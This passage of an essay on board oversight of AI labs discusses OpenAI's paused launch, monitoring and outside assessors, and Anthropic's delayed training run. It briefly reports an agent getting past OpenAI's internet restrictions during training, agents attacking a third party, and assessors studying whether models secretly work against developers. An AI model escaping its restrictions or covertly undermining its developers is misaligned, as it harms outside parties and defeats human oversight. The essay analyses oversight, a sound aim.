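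Executives had many reasons of their own to stop. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed US government websites in ways it hadn't intended. Altman had recently endorsed a call for the industry to slow down, and company leaders were about to meet President Trump, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Postponing a launch then might even have helped the company's reputation. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called stopping a good decision but asked whether companies could be trusted to make the same choice with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

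The decision is therefore little evidence of how much leverage the directors had. The tests were well timed, before the launch, and the result was clear enough for a layperson, but the company supplied the evidence and nobody had to overrule anyone.

Another decision that month was made too quickly for any board to take part. When an agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, the company's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. This was a large improvement on July, when the company took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked somebody.

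Directors can't convene in 15 minutes, so they can only influence such an event through rules they agree on beforehand. For example, they could require certain alarms to stop a run automatically and a written explanation before it restarts. They could then ask why the people on duty needed more than two hours. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack. A rule of this kind would have made that restart a decision for the committee too.

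### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, the company announced agreements with four outside organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

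The access is better than anything outside experts had at TEPCO in its committee's early years. Depending on the task, assessors can use unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. thezvi sets out the terms for each:

- *Apollo Research* has six people inside the company for four months. They are examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
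- *METR* is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It had proposed a broader survey.
- *Transluce* has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that only staff use.
- *Goodfire* is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

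None of the four has the internal auditor's task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety promises.

The main dispute is about conversations with staff. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for assessors to talk to. If anyone else approaches an assessor from Apollo, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Assessors also can't read employees' Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that talking to employees helps outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

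OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety employees, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. The three have an obvious grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them. Even so, an engineer deciding whether to approach an assessor will remember what happened to them.

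Under Apollo's terms, if an employee tells an assessor that a safety test failed, Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. As in Milgrom and Roberts's theory, this gives OpenAI a reason to confirm anything that isn't too damaging, but only if readers are sceptical and can tell roughly what OpenAI refused to confirm. OpenAI may have confidential material removed from the reports, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

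The assessors offer the SSC expert judgment and a fair amount of independence. They cannot stop a launch, and their reports can inform the decision only if directors see them beforehand. The published terms describe reports for the public and findings for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI has protocols for oversight and for resolving disputes with assessors, and the SSC would be a natural body to handle both. It could ask each organisation for its unedited report and a half-hour meeting without managers present. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, may be the most useful to directors because it will cover how test results affect decisions to release models. A good first question would be whether anyone at the company has ever refused a release because of a test result.

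### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model. The delay came much earlier in development than the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, before there was a model to test. Directors can set conditions most easily at this stage, because nobody has promised the model to a customer.

The company's scaling policy doesn't require the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a delay. The executives could have decided alone, so the announcement isn't evidence that directors or trustees had any influence. They may have asked for the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it. The founders' voting power makes a delay they support easy to carry out, even if it costs the new shareholders money, so a delay they opposed would be a much harder test of the board and the trust.

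That test could come when managers want to start training. Before then, Anthropic's safety and risk committee could ask them to list the work the delay is meant to allow, with a date and a name for each item. Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell could see that an item was unfinished without understanding how the work is done. If one is unfinished and managers still want to go ahead, the committee will have to decide whether to object.
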